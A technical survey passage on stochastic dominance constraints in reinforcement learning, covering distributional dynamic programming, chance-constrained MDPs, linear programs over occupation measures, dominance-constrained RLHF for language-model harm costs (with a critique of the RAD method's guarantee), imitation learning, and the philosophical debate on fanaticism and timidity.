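The proof uses two properties that the score must have. Mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their ranking, because each next state is only one part of a mixture. Adding the same amount to both options must not reverse it either, because the agent does not keep track of the rewards it has already collected. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a continuous score with the mixing property ranks distributions by an expected utility. Among expected utilities, only the linear and exponential ones also preserve rankings when the same amount is added to both options.

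Of the two agents who chose between a sure 2 and a coin flip paying 1.5 or 2.8, the one with a utility function lacks the property for added amounts, and the one with rank weights lacks the mixing property. An agent with an exponential utility and λ = −1 values the coin flip at 1.95 and refuses it. With 10 added to every payoff, it values the coin flip at 11.95 against a sure 12 and still refuses. Its choice doesn't change because exp(λ(r + G)) equals exp(λr) times exp(λG), so past rewards multiply the expected utility of every option by the same factor.

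When the objective is the mean, the utility function x + u(x) from a second-order constraint is never exponential, because it is a straight line above the highest threshold. Below that threshold it is steeper if the multiplier is not zero. A binding dominance constraint therefore always leads to a utility function that step-by-step maximization on the ordinary state is not guaranteed to optimize. Storing the whole distribution does not remove this limitation. Marthe and colleagues conclude that classical dynamic programming can also optimize everything that distributional methods can optimize exactly, and that distributional methods have other benefits, such as more stable learning.

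Discounting narrows the class further. The factor γ changes the scale of later returns, so an exponential utility with a fixed λ no longer works. The agent can still optimize an exponential utility by changing λ from step to step, but its best action in a state then also depends on the time step.

### What it can compute for a fixed policy

Evaluating a given policy is easier than choosing one, but it also has limits. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the agent can compute them in each state from the rewards, the discount factor and the same statistics in the next states. The mean is closed by itself. The variance is not, because a mixture of two certain returns, 0 and 2, has a variance that depends on their means, but the mean and variance together are closed. For discounted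 problems, they prove that the only closed finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(G)] are those equivalent to the first m moments of the return G, for some m.

Expected shortfalls have the form E[h(G)] but are not equivalent to such a set. Suppose every reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. The shortfall below 5 depends on the shortfall below (5 − 1)/0.9 = 4.44 one step later, which depends on the shortfall below 3.83 a step after that. Checking the constraint therefore takes more than three shortfalls per state, even if the benchmark has only three values. However, the theorem applies only to a list that must work for every problem. With whole-number rewards, no discounting and a fixed number of steps, the thresholds stay whole numbers, and a finite list is enough.

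*Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) shows that adding other statistics cannot make quantiles closed, although the largest and smallest possible returns can be closed. An agent can therefore compute its worst possible return exactly, and the constraint on that return is what limited the investor's risky share.

Algorithms that learn return distributions have to approximate them, partly because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This matters for dominance because the approximation can miss rare low returns. For example, if a quantile method stores 200 values, the lowest is the 0.25% quantile. For a policy that returns −99 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 3 otherwise, all 200 values are 3.

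A categorical method stores probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. When an update falls between two grid points, the method splits the probability between them so that the mean stays the same. Rowland and colleagues show that this is equivalent to tracking certain averages, which are the differences between the expected shortfalls at neighbouring grid points, divided by the spacing. Their error bound therefore also limits the error in expected shortfall. For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and K grid points from −10 to 10, that error is at most 90/(K − 1), so 901 points keep it to at most 0.1.

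The error also makes returns look riskier, because splitting a return between two neighbouring grid points raises risk without changing the mean. Rowland and colleagues observe that the method overestimates the variance. If the grid covers all possible returns and the probabilities are known, the true return dominates the computed one in the second order. A policy that passes the test on the grid therefore also passes it with its true return, provided the benchmark is known exactly. If the benchmark is a reference policy's distribution computed on the same grid, it also looks riskier than it is, and the guarantee no longer holds.

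### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

The utility function of a dominance constraint fails because the agent forgets what it has already collected, so the remedy is to include that in the state. Bäuerle and Ott did this in 2011 to maximize CVaR. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the added number the stock and update it by

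new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the current step. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, a stock that starts at −5 becomes −4.44 and then −3.83. With the sign reversed, these are the thresholds used at each step in the shortfall calculation. The agent can therefore minimize the expected shortfall below 5 with an ordinary recursion on the pair of state and stock.

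CVaR then needs only one more search. By the formula that linked thresholds to ranks, the highest CVaR at level p is the maximum over t of

t − (1/p) · (the smallest expected shortfall below t that any policy can achieve).

The agent solves the shortfall problem for every starting stock at once and then picks the best t. An approximate solution is enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that if the shortfall is within ε of the best and the grid for t has spacing ε, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the best.

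They also show which scores this method can optimize. A score's ranking of distributions must stay the same when the distributions are mixed and when every outcome, including the stock, is multiplied by γ. If either property is missing, choosing the best-looking action in each state gives a suboptimal policy in some problem, even if the agent starts from the optimal distribution. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the method can optimize every expected utility, including those from dominance constraints.

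With discounting, a multiplier meets the condition if all its weight is on one threshold. The agent can then start the stock at minus that threshold, which puts the utility's only kink at zero, where scaling does not move it. With weight on two or more thresholds, at least one kink is not at zero, and multiplying by γ can reverse a ranking. Bäuerle and Rieder's 2014 method avoids this problem for continuous increasing utility functions by storing two numbers, the discounted reward so far and the current discount γᵗ.

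First-order constraints are riskier in problems without a fixed end, because their multipliers are step functions. In a small example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent maximizes the probability of a positive return. At each step it can wait, which gives a reward of 0, or stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stopping later is still certain to give a positive return, so waiting ties with stopping at every step. An agent that breaks the ties in favour of waiting never stops and gets no reward. When there is discounting, utility functions with a limited slope, such as those from second-order constraints, prevent this.

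State augmentation solves the problem only for a given utility function. To enforce a dominance constraint, a solver must also search for the multiplier and, at the right multiplier, randomize among tied policies so that the constraint holds. The larger state also adds computation, and Marthe and colleagues say such algorithms require much more of it in practice. However, a neural network can take the stock as an extra input. In tests on the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that reached different target scores depending on its starting stock.

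### Chance constraints with a remaining budget

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the same idea for a limit on total cost. The discounted cost of an episode must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. Their state includes the remaining budget b and the time h, and the probability of exceeding the budget follows the recursion

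q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − cost at time h, h + 1), summed over the next states s′,

where a is the action that the policy takes. To keep the table finite, the method rounds the budget down and each cost up, and ignores costs after a cutoff time once they can add up to no more than a small allowance, which it subtracts from the budget. Any policy that passes the rounded test therefore also meets the original constraint.

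With γ = 0.9, a budget of 5, and an allowance and rounding step of 0.01, the cutoff is 70 steps and there are 501 budget levels, so each original state has about 35,000 versions. Constraints on several different costs would multiply the number of budget levels. A first-order dominance constraint requires only one running total, because it limits the same total at many levels.

Lu and Yi also ask how much data an agent needs if it has to learn the transition probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of sampled transitions is proportional to the number of state–action pairs times

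1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²),

where ε is the accuracy of the return and ρ is the safety margin on the violation probability. They prove that no method can do with substantially less. The result assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states. It also assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal deterministic policy under the constraint, and the paper does not show that such a planner can run in polynomial time.

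### A linear program over long-run frequencies

Haskell and Jain avoid choosing one state at a time. Their variables are x(s, a), the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, known as an occupation measure. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is:

maximize the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a), subject to

- for every state, the share of steps spent there equals the share of steps that lead there
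- the shares are non-negative and add up to 1
- the sum of x(s, a) · max(t − z(s, a), 0) is at most E[max(t − Y, 0)], for every benchmark value t.

Here r is the reward to maximize and z is the reward to constrain, and the two can be the same. The dominance constraint is linear in the shares, so the problem is a linear program and has a multiplier even without a strictly feasible policy. The optimal policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a).

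The dual problem gives a modified Bellman equation:

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + u(z(s, a)) + Σ P(j | s, a) · h(j) }, summed over the next states j.

The constraint adds the new term u(z(s, a)) to each reward, where u is again a risk-averse utility function. Here g is the average reward per step with this term included, and h(s) measures how much better it is to start in s than in some baseline state. The best mean reward under the constraint is g − E[u(Y)].

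Suppose a working machine can run gently for a reward of 2 or hard for a reward of 4. Running hard breaks it half the time, and it then spends one step in repair with a reward of 0. Always running hard gives a mean reward of 2.67. If the benchmark reward Y is 0 with probability 1/6 and 2 otherwise, the machine may be in repair for at most one step in six. The best policy then runs it hard 40% of the time when it works, for a mean of 2.33. The multiplier is u(x) = −max(2 − x, 0), which subtracts 2 from the reward of every repair step. With this change, always running gently and always running hard both average 2 per step, so g = 2. Since E[u(Y)] = −1/3, the constrained mean is g − E[u(Y)] = 2.33.

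For very large problems, Haskell and Jain suggest approximating h and u with a limited number of basis functions and checking the dual constraints only on sampled state–action pairs. A result they cite implies that, with 50 coefficients, about 143,000 samples are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of the constraints, weighted by the sampling distribution, are violated. This number does not depend on the number of states.

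### Single-step rewards and the return

Haskell and Jain constrain the long-run distribution of single-step rewards rather than the distribution of the return. In the example, the constraint limits how often the machine is in repair but not whether the repairs come close together.

Suppose one machine alternates between rewards of 0 and 2, and another flips a coin on its first day and then gives 0 forever or 2 forever. On average, both give 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so for any benchmark, either both machines satisfy the dominance constraint on single-step rewards or neither does. Over 100 days, the first machine always gives a total of 100, and the second gives 0 or 200. If the alternating machine is the reference policy and its single-step reward distribution is the benchmark, the coin-flip machine satisfies the constraint, but its return does not dominate the reference's.

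The constraint can also be too strict. The alternating machine fails against a benchmark that pays 1 every day because it falls short every other day, even though both pay the same total over 100 days.

These examples contradict the paper's claim that the constraint "comprehensively accounts for the variation in policies", although the constraint gives a partial guarantee. The shortfall of an average is at most the average of the shortfalls, so if the single-step rewards dominate Y in the second order, the average reward over the run also dominates Y. This guarantee is weak when good and bad steps offset each other, because the reference's average reward then varies much less than its single-step rewards. A constraint on single steps makes sense when each step matters separately, as it does for a power company whose customers need electricity every day.

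The discounted version also needs an adjustment, because it compares the discounted sum of all the single-step shortfalls with one expected shortfall of Y. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on the steps add up to 10, so a policy whose every reward has Y's distribution has ten times the allowed shortfall. Multiplying the benchmark's side by 10 corrects this.

For an episode with a fixed number of steps, the linear program can constrain the return itself if the state includes the time and the reward collected so far. The probability of each total reward is then linear in the program's variables, so each threshold gives one linear inequality. Even first-order dominance needs no binary variables, because the policy can randomize. In the two-step example, the solution is the plan that gambles only after a first reward of 2.

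The program can be very large, with about 25 million variables for 1,000 states, five actions, 100 steps and rewards of 0 or 1. If rewards can take many values, the program also needs a grid for the total reward. A language model has far too many states for a table of them, so training on that scale adjusts the policy's parameters directly.

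## Training policies to dominate a reference policy

One common way to adjust a language model's parameters is to use policy gradients. The model produces answers, a score rates each answer, and a small change to the parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method uses the identity

∇E[score] = E[score × ∇ log(probability of the sampled actions under the policy)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so training does not need Bellman's equation. If the score of an outcome x is x + u(x), where u is the multiplier of a dominance constraint, each step increases the Lagrangian. The benchmark can be another policy, which training samples in the same way.

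Several methods combine dominance with reinforcement learning, but they use it at different points, and some put no dominance constraint on the final policy.

### Dominance as a rule for exploring

Martin and colleagues use second-order dominance only to choose actions while the agent gathers data. In each state, the agent takes the action whose estimated return distribution dominates those of all the other actions. If there is no such action, it picks at random among the actions with the highest mean return. The agent then updates its estimates as if it would always take the action with the highest mean return, so it still learns a policy that maximizes mean return.

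Even during exploration, the rule matters mainly when means are tied, because an action cannot dominate another that has a higher mean. The agent takes a sure 2 over a coin flip that pays 1 or 3, which has the same mean. If the coin flip pays 1 or 3.02, neither option dominates, and the agent chooses the flip because its mean is 0.01 higher. Exact ties are rare with precise numbers, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge, but common when values are rounded or the comparison allows a tolerance.

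The main test uses cliff walking, a standard grid problem in which an agent walks from a start to a goal and gets a reward of −100 if it steps off a cliff. The rewards are changed so that two routes have the same mean. The top route has fixed rewards, and the bottom route has slightly random ones. The test compares the dominance rule over 50 trials with CVaR rules at levels 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, and with a rule that usually takes the action with the highest mean and sometimes a random one.

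The dominance agent settled on the top route, and the agent that mostly chose actions by their estimated mean return settled on the bottom one. The dominance agent also fell off the cliff significantly less often during training than the CVaR agents, which explored more. These results support the claim that dominance breaks ties in favour of certainty without anyone choosing a risk level. The dominance rule never accepts a lower estimated mean return, so the experiment cannot show how much return it would trade for safety. The rule also doesn't limit the number of falls.

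### Improving a policy until no other dominates it

A constraint with a fixed benchmark can leave two permitted policies tied even if one dominates the other. For example, a sure 2 and a coin flip that pays 1 or 3 both have a mean of 2 and dominate a benchmark that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, but the sure 2 also dominates the coin flip. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) therefore drop the fixed benchmark in *Beyond Expectations* and look for a policy that no other policy dominates by a margin, meaning that no other policy has an expected shortfall lower by more than ε at every threshold in an interval [a, b].

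Their algorithm repeatedly improves on its own current policy:

1. Take the current policy as the reference and make a copy of it.
2. Run the copy and the reference for N episodes each, and estimate their expected shortfalls.
3. Find the threshold at which the copy compares worst with the reference. Give each of the copy's episodes a penalty equal to its shortfall below that threshold.
4. Adjust the copy's parameters so that heavily penalized episodes become less likely, and return to step 2.
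5. Once the copy's estimated shortfall is lower than the reference's by at least ε/2 at every threshold, make the copy the new reference and start again. If this doesn't happen within a set number of steps, return the reference.

With enough samples, each new reference has a true shortfall at least ε/4 lower than the last one at every threshold. If no shortfall exceeds C, there can be at most 4C/ε new references, so the algorithm must stop. Unless the algorithm never replaces the initial policy, its final policy has a lower expected shortfall than the initial one throughout [a, b], which is a form of dominance over that policy.

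Cen and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy that meets their definition in on the order of 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that outcomes are concave in the parameters and that the sampling probabilities don't depend on the parameters. Portfolios meet these assumptions, but in reinforcement learning, changing the parameters changes the probabilities of the episodes. The test in step 5 still works there, so an accepted policy is an improvement. But the algorithm may fail to find a further improvement because small steps don't reach it.

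The definition also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. For the investor's portfolios, which pay 2 − 2w, 2 + w or 2 + 4w, the result depends on the interval of thresholds. If the interval runs from 1 to 6, the method returns whatever share w it starts with. A larger w has a worse lowest payoff, so its shortfall at threshold 1 is no smaller, and a smaller w has a lower mean, so its shortfall at threshold 6 is larger. If the interval runs from 1 to 3, the all-risky portfolio (w = 1) no longer qualifies, because the expected shortfall of w = 1/4 is at least 0.25 lower at every threshold. A payoff of 6 now counts the same as a payoff of 3. Starting from w = 1 and taking small steps, the method ends near w = 1/2.

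The interval of thresholds must also start above the current policy's worst outcome, which can rise during training. Suppose the current policy always returns 2, another policy always returns 5, and the thresholds start at 1. Neither policy has any shortfall below 1, so the second is no better at that threshold. The method requires improvement at every threshold, so it keeps the first policy. Cen and colleagues restrict the thresholds partly to avoid such comparisons, where both shortfalls are zero.

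For reinforcement learning, they tested the algorithm on another version of cliff walking, in which the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. They set the probability of slipping and the discount factor so that a short route near the cliff and a longer, safer one had similar mean returns. Standard policy-gradient training reached a mean return of 0.479 and the dominance method reached 0.484, but the standard policy fell more often and had the higher expected shortfall. As in Martin and colleagues' experiment, the agent could be safer with almost no loss of mean return because the means were so close.

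### A constraint on a language model's harm costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which applies dominance to language models. RAD builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a model trained on their choices predicts how much they would like a new answer. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains two such models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It then maximizes the mean reward while keeping the mean cost below a limit.

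RAD keeps both models and the objective but replaces the limit on the mean cost. The reference policy is the starting model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no reinforcement learning. Let q_ref(p) and q_new(p) be the costs at position p from the cheapest answer to the most expensive, for the reference and for the model in training. RAD maximizes the mean reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, subject to

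∫₀¹ max(q_ref(p) − q_new(p), 0) dp ≥ κ.

At each rank, the integrand is the amount by which the new model's cost is lower than the reference's, or zero if it is higher. The integral, referred to below as the quantile gap, adds up these improvements over all ranks.

The quantile gap is also the value of an optimal-transport problem. The problem pairs the reference's answers with the new model's, and a pair with reference cost y and new-model cost x has penalty max(y − x, 0). The gap is the smallest average penalty over all pairings, and pairing answers by rank achieves it. RAD represents each distribution by its costs at N quantile levels. It adds a small entropy term to the transport problem, which smooths the corners where a cost of the new model crosses one of the reference's, and solves the problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix.

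The paper presents its constraint as first-order dominance, but the inequality only requires enough total improvement, so the new model can still be worse at some ranks.

### A worse model that satisfies the constraint

Suppose the reference model's four equally likely answers each have a cost of 20, while the new model's have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100. The new model's cost is lower by 20 at three of the four ranks, so the quantile gap is 60/4 = 15. The constraint holds with κ = 10, the value used in the paper's experiments, even though the mean cost has risen from 20 to 25 and the worst cost from 20 to 100.

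To see what went wrong, let I be the total improvement, which is the quantile gap above, and let W be the total worsening, the average of max(q_new − q_ref, 0). In the example, W is 80/4 = 20. The paper proves that

mean cost of the reference − mean cost of the new model = I − W,

which here gives 15 − 20 = −5. The constraint therefore guarantees a lower mean only if W is below κ. If W is zero, the new model dominates the reference in the first order and its mean cost is lower by at least κ.

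| Constraint | Requirement | The example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | W = 0 | Fails |
| Mean cost lower by at least 10 | I − W ≥ 10 | Fails |
| RAD with all ranks weighted equally | I ≥ 10 | Passes |

Since W is never negative, any model that lowers the mean cost by 10 also satisfies RAD's constraint. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the starting model's mean cost was about 0, so the paper set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to match κ = 10. The unweighted RAD constraint therefore allowed every model that Safe RLHF's constraint allowed, as well as others. If unweighted RAD produced a safer model, the cause would have to be the training process rather than a stricter constraint.

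The paper states that W typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this, and the paper reports only the difference I − W. Measured against the starting model, that difference was positive for every version of RAD, so the trained models lowered the mean cost, but it is unknown whether they became worse at some ranks. Constraining W to stay below a small tolerance would address the problem directly. W is the smallest average reduction in the new model's costs that would make it dominate the reference in the first order, so it is the first-order counterpart of the distance that Dentcheva and Yi penalize.

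The guarantee has two other weaknesses that limiting W would not fix. First, the distributions pool all prompts, so a model can become more harmful on medical questions if it becomes less harmful elsewhere. Second, the size of a gap depends on the scale of the cost model, whereas first-order dominance uses only the ranking of the answers. That scale comes from pairwise comparisons, where a cost difference is the log-odds that people judge one answer more harmful than another. A difference of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, far beyond what a set of comparisons is likely to measure reliably.

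### Weights on the most expensive answers

RAD can also weight the improvement at each rank by a function w(p) that integrates to 1. The same identity then holds for the weighted versions of I and W, with a weighted average of the costs in place of the mean. This average is a spectral risk measure if the weights never decrease as the cost rises.

The paper trains seven versions, which differ in how they weight answers by cost rank. The tenth of answers with the highest costs gets 10% of the weight when all ranks count equally, 19% under linear weights, about 27% under the paper's power and exponential weights, and all of it under CVaR weights. Of the other two versions, one uses a weighting from insurance pricing named after Shaun Wang, and the other uses a smoothed version of value-at-risk, which concentrates on costs near the 90th percentile.

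Putting more weight on high-cost answers can exclude the earlier example. Under CVaR weights, the constraint fails because the new model's highest-cost tenth of answers costs 100 instead of 20, which leaves no improvement to count. But the constraint can still accept a model with a worse tail if the high costs are concentrated in fewer answers. Suppose 99% of the new model's answers cost 0 and 1% cost 1,000, while the reference's still cost 20. Nine tenths of the highest-cost tenth have improved by 20, so the weighted improvement is 18 and the constraint is satisfied, even though the average cost of that tenth has risen from 20 to 100.

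### How the gradient scores an answer

To train the model, RAD needs to know how each sampled answer affects the quantile gap. The estimator multiplies two slopes at each quantile level. The first is the change in the gap when the cost at that level changes. Apart from the smoothing, it is −1/N where the new model is cheaper than the reference and zero where it is more expensive. The second is the change in that cost when the parameters change, which the policy-gradient identity estimates from samples. The result is a bonus for an answer of cost c:

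(λ/N) × the number of levels i at which the new model is cheaper than the reference and c ≤ q_i,

where q_i is the new model's cost at level i. The multiplier λ rises while the gap is below κ and falls when it is above. In the weighted versions, each level counts in proportion to its weight.

In the four-answer example, an answer with cost 0 gets a bonus of 3λ/4, while answers with cost 20 or 100 get none. Training therefore favours answers with cost 0 but does not favour a cost of 20 over a cost of 100.

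The exact slope of a quantile involves dividing by the probability density of costs at that point. This density is unknown, so RAD's estimator also drops it, an approximation taken from earlier work. Suppose the new model already has lower costs than the reference at every quantile. With the density included, an answer's bonus would fall linearly with its cost, as it does when training minimizes the mean. Without it, the bonus is λ times the share of answers that cost at least as much. The bonus then depends only on an answer's rank, so raising the highest cost from 100 to 1,000 does not change any bonus. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to control rare and very costly answers.

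CVaR weights concentrate the pressure on high-cost answers, though the weights still depend on each answer's rank. If the new model has a lower cost at every quantile, the 90% of answers with the lowest costs all get the full bonus, and the bonus falls steadily to zero across the remaining 10%.

### Results against Safe RLHF

The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a collection of human comparisons of answers by helpfulness and by harmfulness. It measured the share of answers to held-out BeaverTails prompts that were safe according to the cost model that guided the training. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful. The table gives averages over three training runs, and its HarmBench columns compare each version of RAD with Safe RLHF.

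| Model | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, value-at-risk | 0.88 | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 0.94 | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 0.96 | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 0.96 | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
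| RAD, Wang | 0.96 | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

Safe RLHF and every version of RAD were much safer than the starting model. The paper claims that RAD models consistently produce a higher share of safe answers than both baselines, but its own figures show that the equal-weights and value-at-risk versions do not. The equal-weights version, which is closest to plain first-order dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF on either test.

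On HarmBench, five of the seven versions won more often than they lost. The gaps are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. The CVaR version, for example, won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points. Power weights give the clearest advantage, since their win and loss rates differ by almost 10 points and each varied by less than 3. Against the starting model, Safe RLHF won 68% of comparisons and the versions of RAD won between 67% and 77%.

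The trade-off is clearest in the CVaR version, which produced the largest share of safe answers. Its highest-cost answers had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF's, but its overall mean cost was higher. Its answers also received the higher reward score less often than Safe RLHF's, as did those of the value-at-risk and linear versions. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

It is hard to tell how much of any difference between RAD and Safe RLHF comes from the constraint, because RAD used a simple policy gradient with two sampled answers per prompt, while the Safe RLHF runs also trained a separate network to predict future scores. Training Safe RLHF's mean constraint with RAD's simpler algorithm would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such run. The results are encouraging for training that puts more weight on the answers with the highest cost scores, but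 they provide little evidence for dominance itself.

### Preferred answers against rejected ones

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk et al., 2024) uses the same link between dominance and optimal transport, but works directly with a set of preferred answers and a set of rejected ones. An answer's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Training penalizes the model when the preferred answers' scores fail to first-order dominate the rejected answers' scores. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* points out that these scores therefore have a fixed parametric form, whereas RAD's costs come from a separate model and RAD needs only samples of them.

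If the violation is zero, the preferred scores are at least as high as the rejected ones at every rank, but the model may still score the rejected answer higher on some prompts. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected one 2 on a first prompt, and 3 and 0 on a second. The preferred scores of 1 and 3 dominate the rejected scores of 0 and 2, although the model ranks the first pair incorrectly. The constraint also doesn't compare the new model's answers with those of the starting model, which a user would want from a safety guarantee.

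### Imitating demonstrations

Sometimes there is no reward function, only examples of people or programs doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the examples. The classical approach matches the learner's average of certain features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, to the demonstrators' average. If the true cost is a weighted sum of those features, the learner's mean cost equals the demonstrators', but the learner may still have more bad runs.

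*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this from means to distributions. It infers a distribution of rewards by reducing violations of first-order dominance between the returns of the expert and the learner. The comparison depends on the inferred rewards, so even a perfect match is weak evidence about the true returns if those rewards omit something. If the inferred reward for driving depends only on speed, a learner can reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns while following the car in front much too closely.

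Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid inferring a reward. They assume that demonstrators aim for behaviour they find acceptable, which need not be optimal, and that the standard can change from one demonstration to the next. For each feature k, let f_k be a cost that the demonstrator would like to be low. The subdominance of a run x relative to a demonstration d is

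Σ_k max( α_k (f_k(x) − f_k(d)) + 1, 0 ),

where α_k > 0 sets the required margin. The sum is zero exactly when the run beats the demonstration on every feature by at least 1/α_k. For example, if a demonstration has costs of 4 and 3, a run has costs of 2 and 2.5, and both α_k are 1, the subdominance is 0.5. The run is better on both features, but only by 0.5 on the second.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced subdominance for imitation in 2022. They chose the weights of a cost function so that the best run under that function would have low subdominance. Shah and colleagues instead use subdominance directly as the score in a policy gradient, which allows policies that no single cost function would produce.

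A run with zero subdominance is acceptable to the demonstrator under every cost function that adds up the features, or increasing functions of them, with non-negative weights. If every run of the policy beat every demonstration in this way, then under all those cost functions the policy's total cost would also be no more likely than the demonstrations' to exceed any given level. In practice a policy beats only some of the demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues bound how often it will beat new ones. If the trained policy misses the margin on at least one feature for 30 of 100 demonstrations, its runs are acceptable for at least 70% of new demonstrations on average. The bound requires independent demonstrations, a convex set of achievable features and a policy that actually minimizes the subdominance, and it doesn't limit how bad the runs can be for the other 30%.

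The experiments used five simulated control tasks, with 100 demonstrations each from a deliberately suboptimal program. Shah and colleagues scored each policy by how often its runs beat held-out demonstrations on every feature, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. Their main method scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on all five tasks, and its lowest score, on a lunar lander, was hardly better than a random demonstration's. A competing method that trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrations scored 6.40 on one task and 3.99 on another, but 0 on two others. With human demonstrations on the lunar lander, the main method had a mean return of 193, compared with 173 for the demonstrators, while every competing method averaged below zero.

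## Dominance constraints, tiny chances of huge payoffs, and inaction

An agent that maximizes its mean return will give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. A dominance constraint limits how much the agent can risk on such bets, but a strict constraint also forbids risks that most people take every day. Philosophers have studied both problems, and one of their results limits what any fix to the constraint can achieve.

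### Fanatical and timid theories

Beckstead and Thomas (2021) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory, which others call fanatical, recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

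A chain of small trades shows why. Someone with a sure gain of 1 can trade it for a 99% chance of a thousand, then trade that for about a 98% chance of a million, and so on, with each trade multiplying the probability by 0.99. If the payoffs grow fast enough, someone who is never timid accepts every trade. After 2,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in a billion. If their ranking of gambles is transitive, they must prefer this last gamble to the sure 1.

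Maximizing the mean of unbounded payoffs is fanatical. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains, which are probably physically impossible but would have enormous value. A bounded utility function avoids this but is timid, because near the bound even an enormous gain adds almost no utility. Tomi Francis, in *Summary*, gives an everyday example of timidity. A car might kill you on the way to the shops, but it would be unreasonable to stay at home and run out of toilet paper.

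Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that the choice does not affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument from remote events or by a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. A fanatic in Russell's sense also thinks that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

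### Three cases with a benchmark of 1

The following cases are original calculations, not results from the literature. In each, the agent maximizes its mean payoff, and the payoff must second-order dominate a guaranteed payoff of 1.

1. The long shot: a gamble pays N with probability p and otherwise 0.
2. The surplus: the agent can secure 1.2, and it can stake any part of this on a ticket. The ticket pays N times the stake with probability p and otherwise nothing, and pN is above 1.
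3. The small risk: an option pays 2 with probability 0.999 and otherwise 0.99.

The long shot's expected shortfall below 1 is 1 − p and the benchmark's is zero, so the constraint rejects the gamble whenever p < 1, however large N is. An agent under this constraint will never give up a sure 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge payoff. But it will also refuse when p is 99.9999% and N is a trillion, which is timid. The constraint would accept the gamble at p = 1, so this is also an example of the sensitivity to tiny differences in probability that Wilkinson objects to.

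An agent with a sure 1.2 can stake at most 0.2 on the ticket, because it could lose the whole stake and the constraint requires it to end with at least 1. If the ticket pays N times the stake with probability p, staking s gives a mean of 1.2 + s(pN − 1). This rises with s when pN > 1, so the agent stakes the full 0.2. For example, if the ticket wins once in a billion times and pays 2 billion times the stake, the mean rises from 1.2 to 1.4, but the agent almost always ends with 1. Under the same constraint, an agent that could secure 100 would stake 99.

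The investor from the earlier sections behaves the same way. Suppose the risky asset's best payoff rises from 6 to N. The worst payoff, 2 − 2w, stays the same, so the risky share w stays at 1/2. An extra unit of w now adds (N − 3)/3 to the mean and still adds 2/3 to the expected shortfall below 2, so the multiplier on threshold 2 becomes (N − 3)/2, which is 1.5 at N = 6 and 499.5 at N = 1,002.

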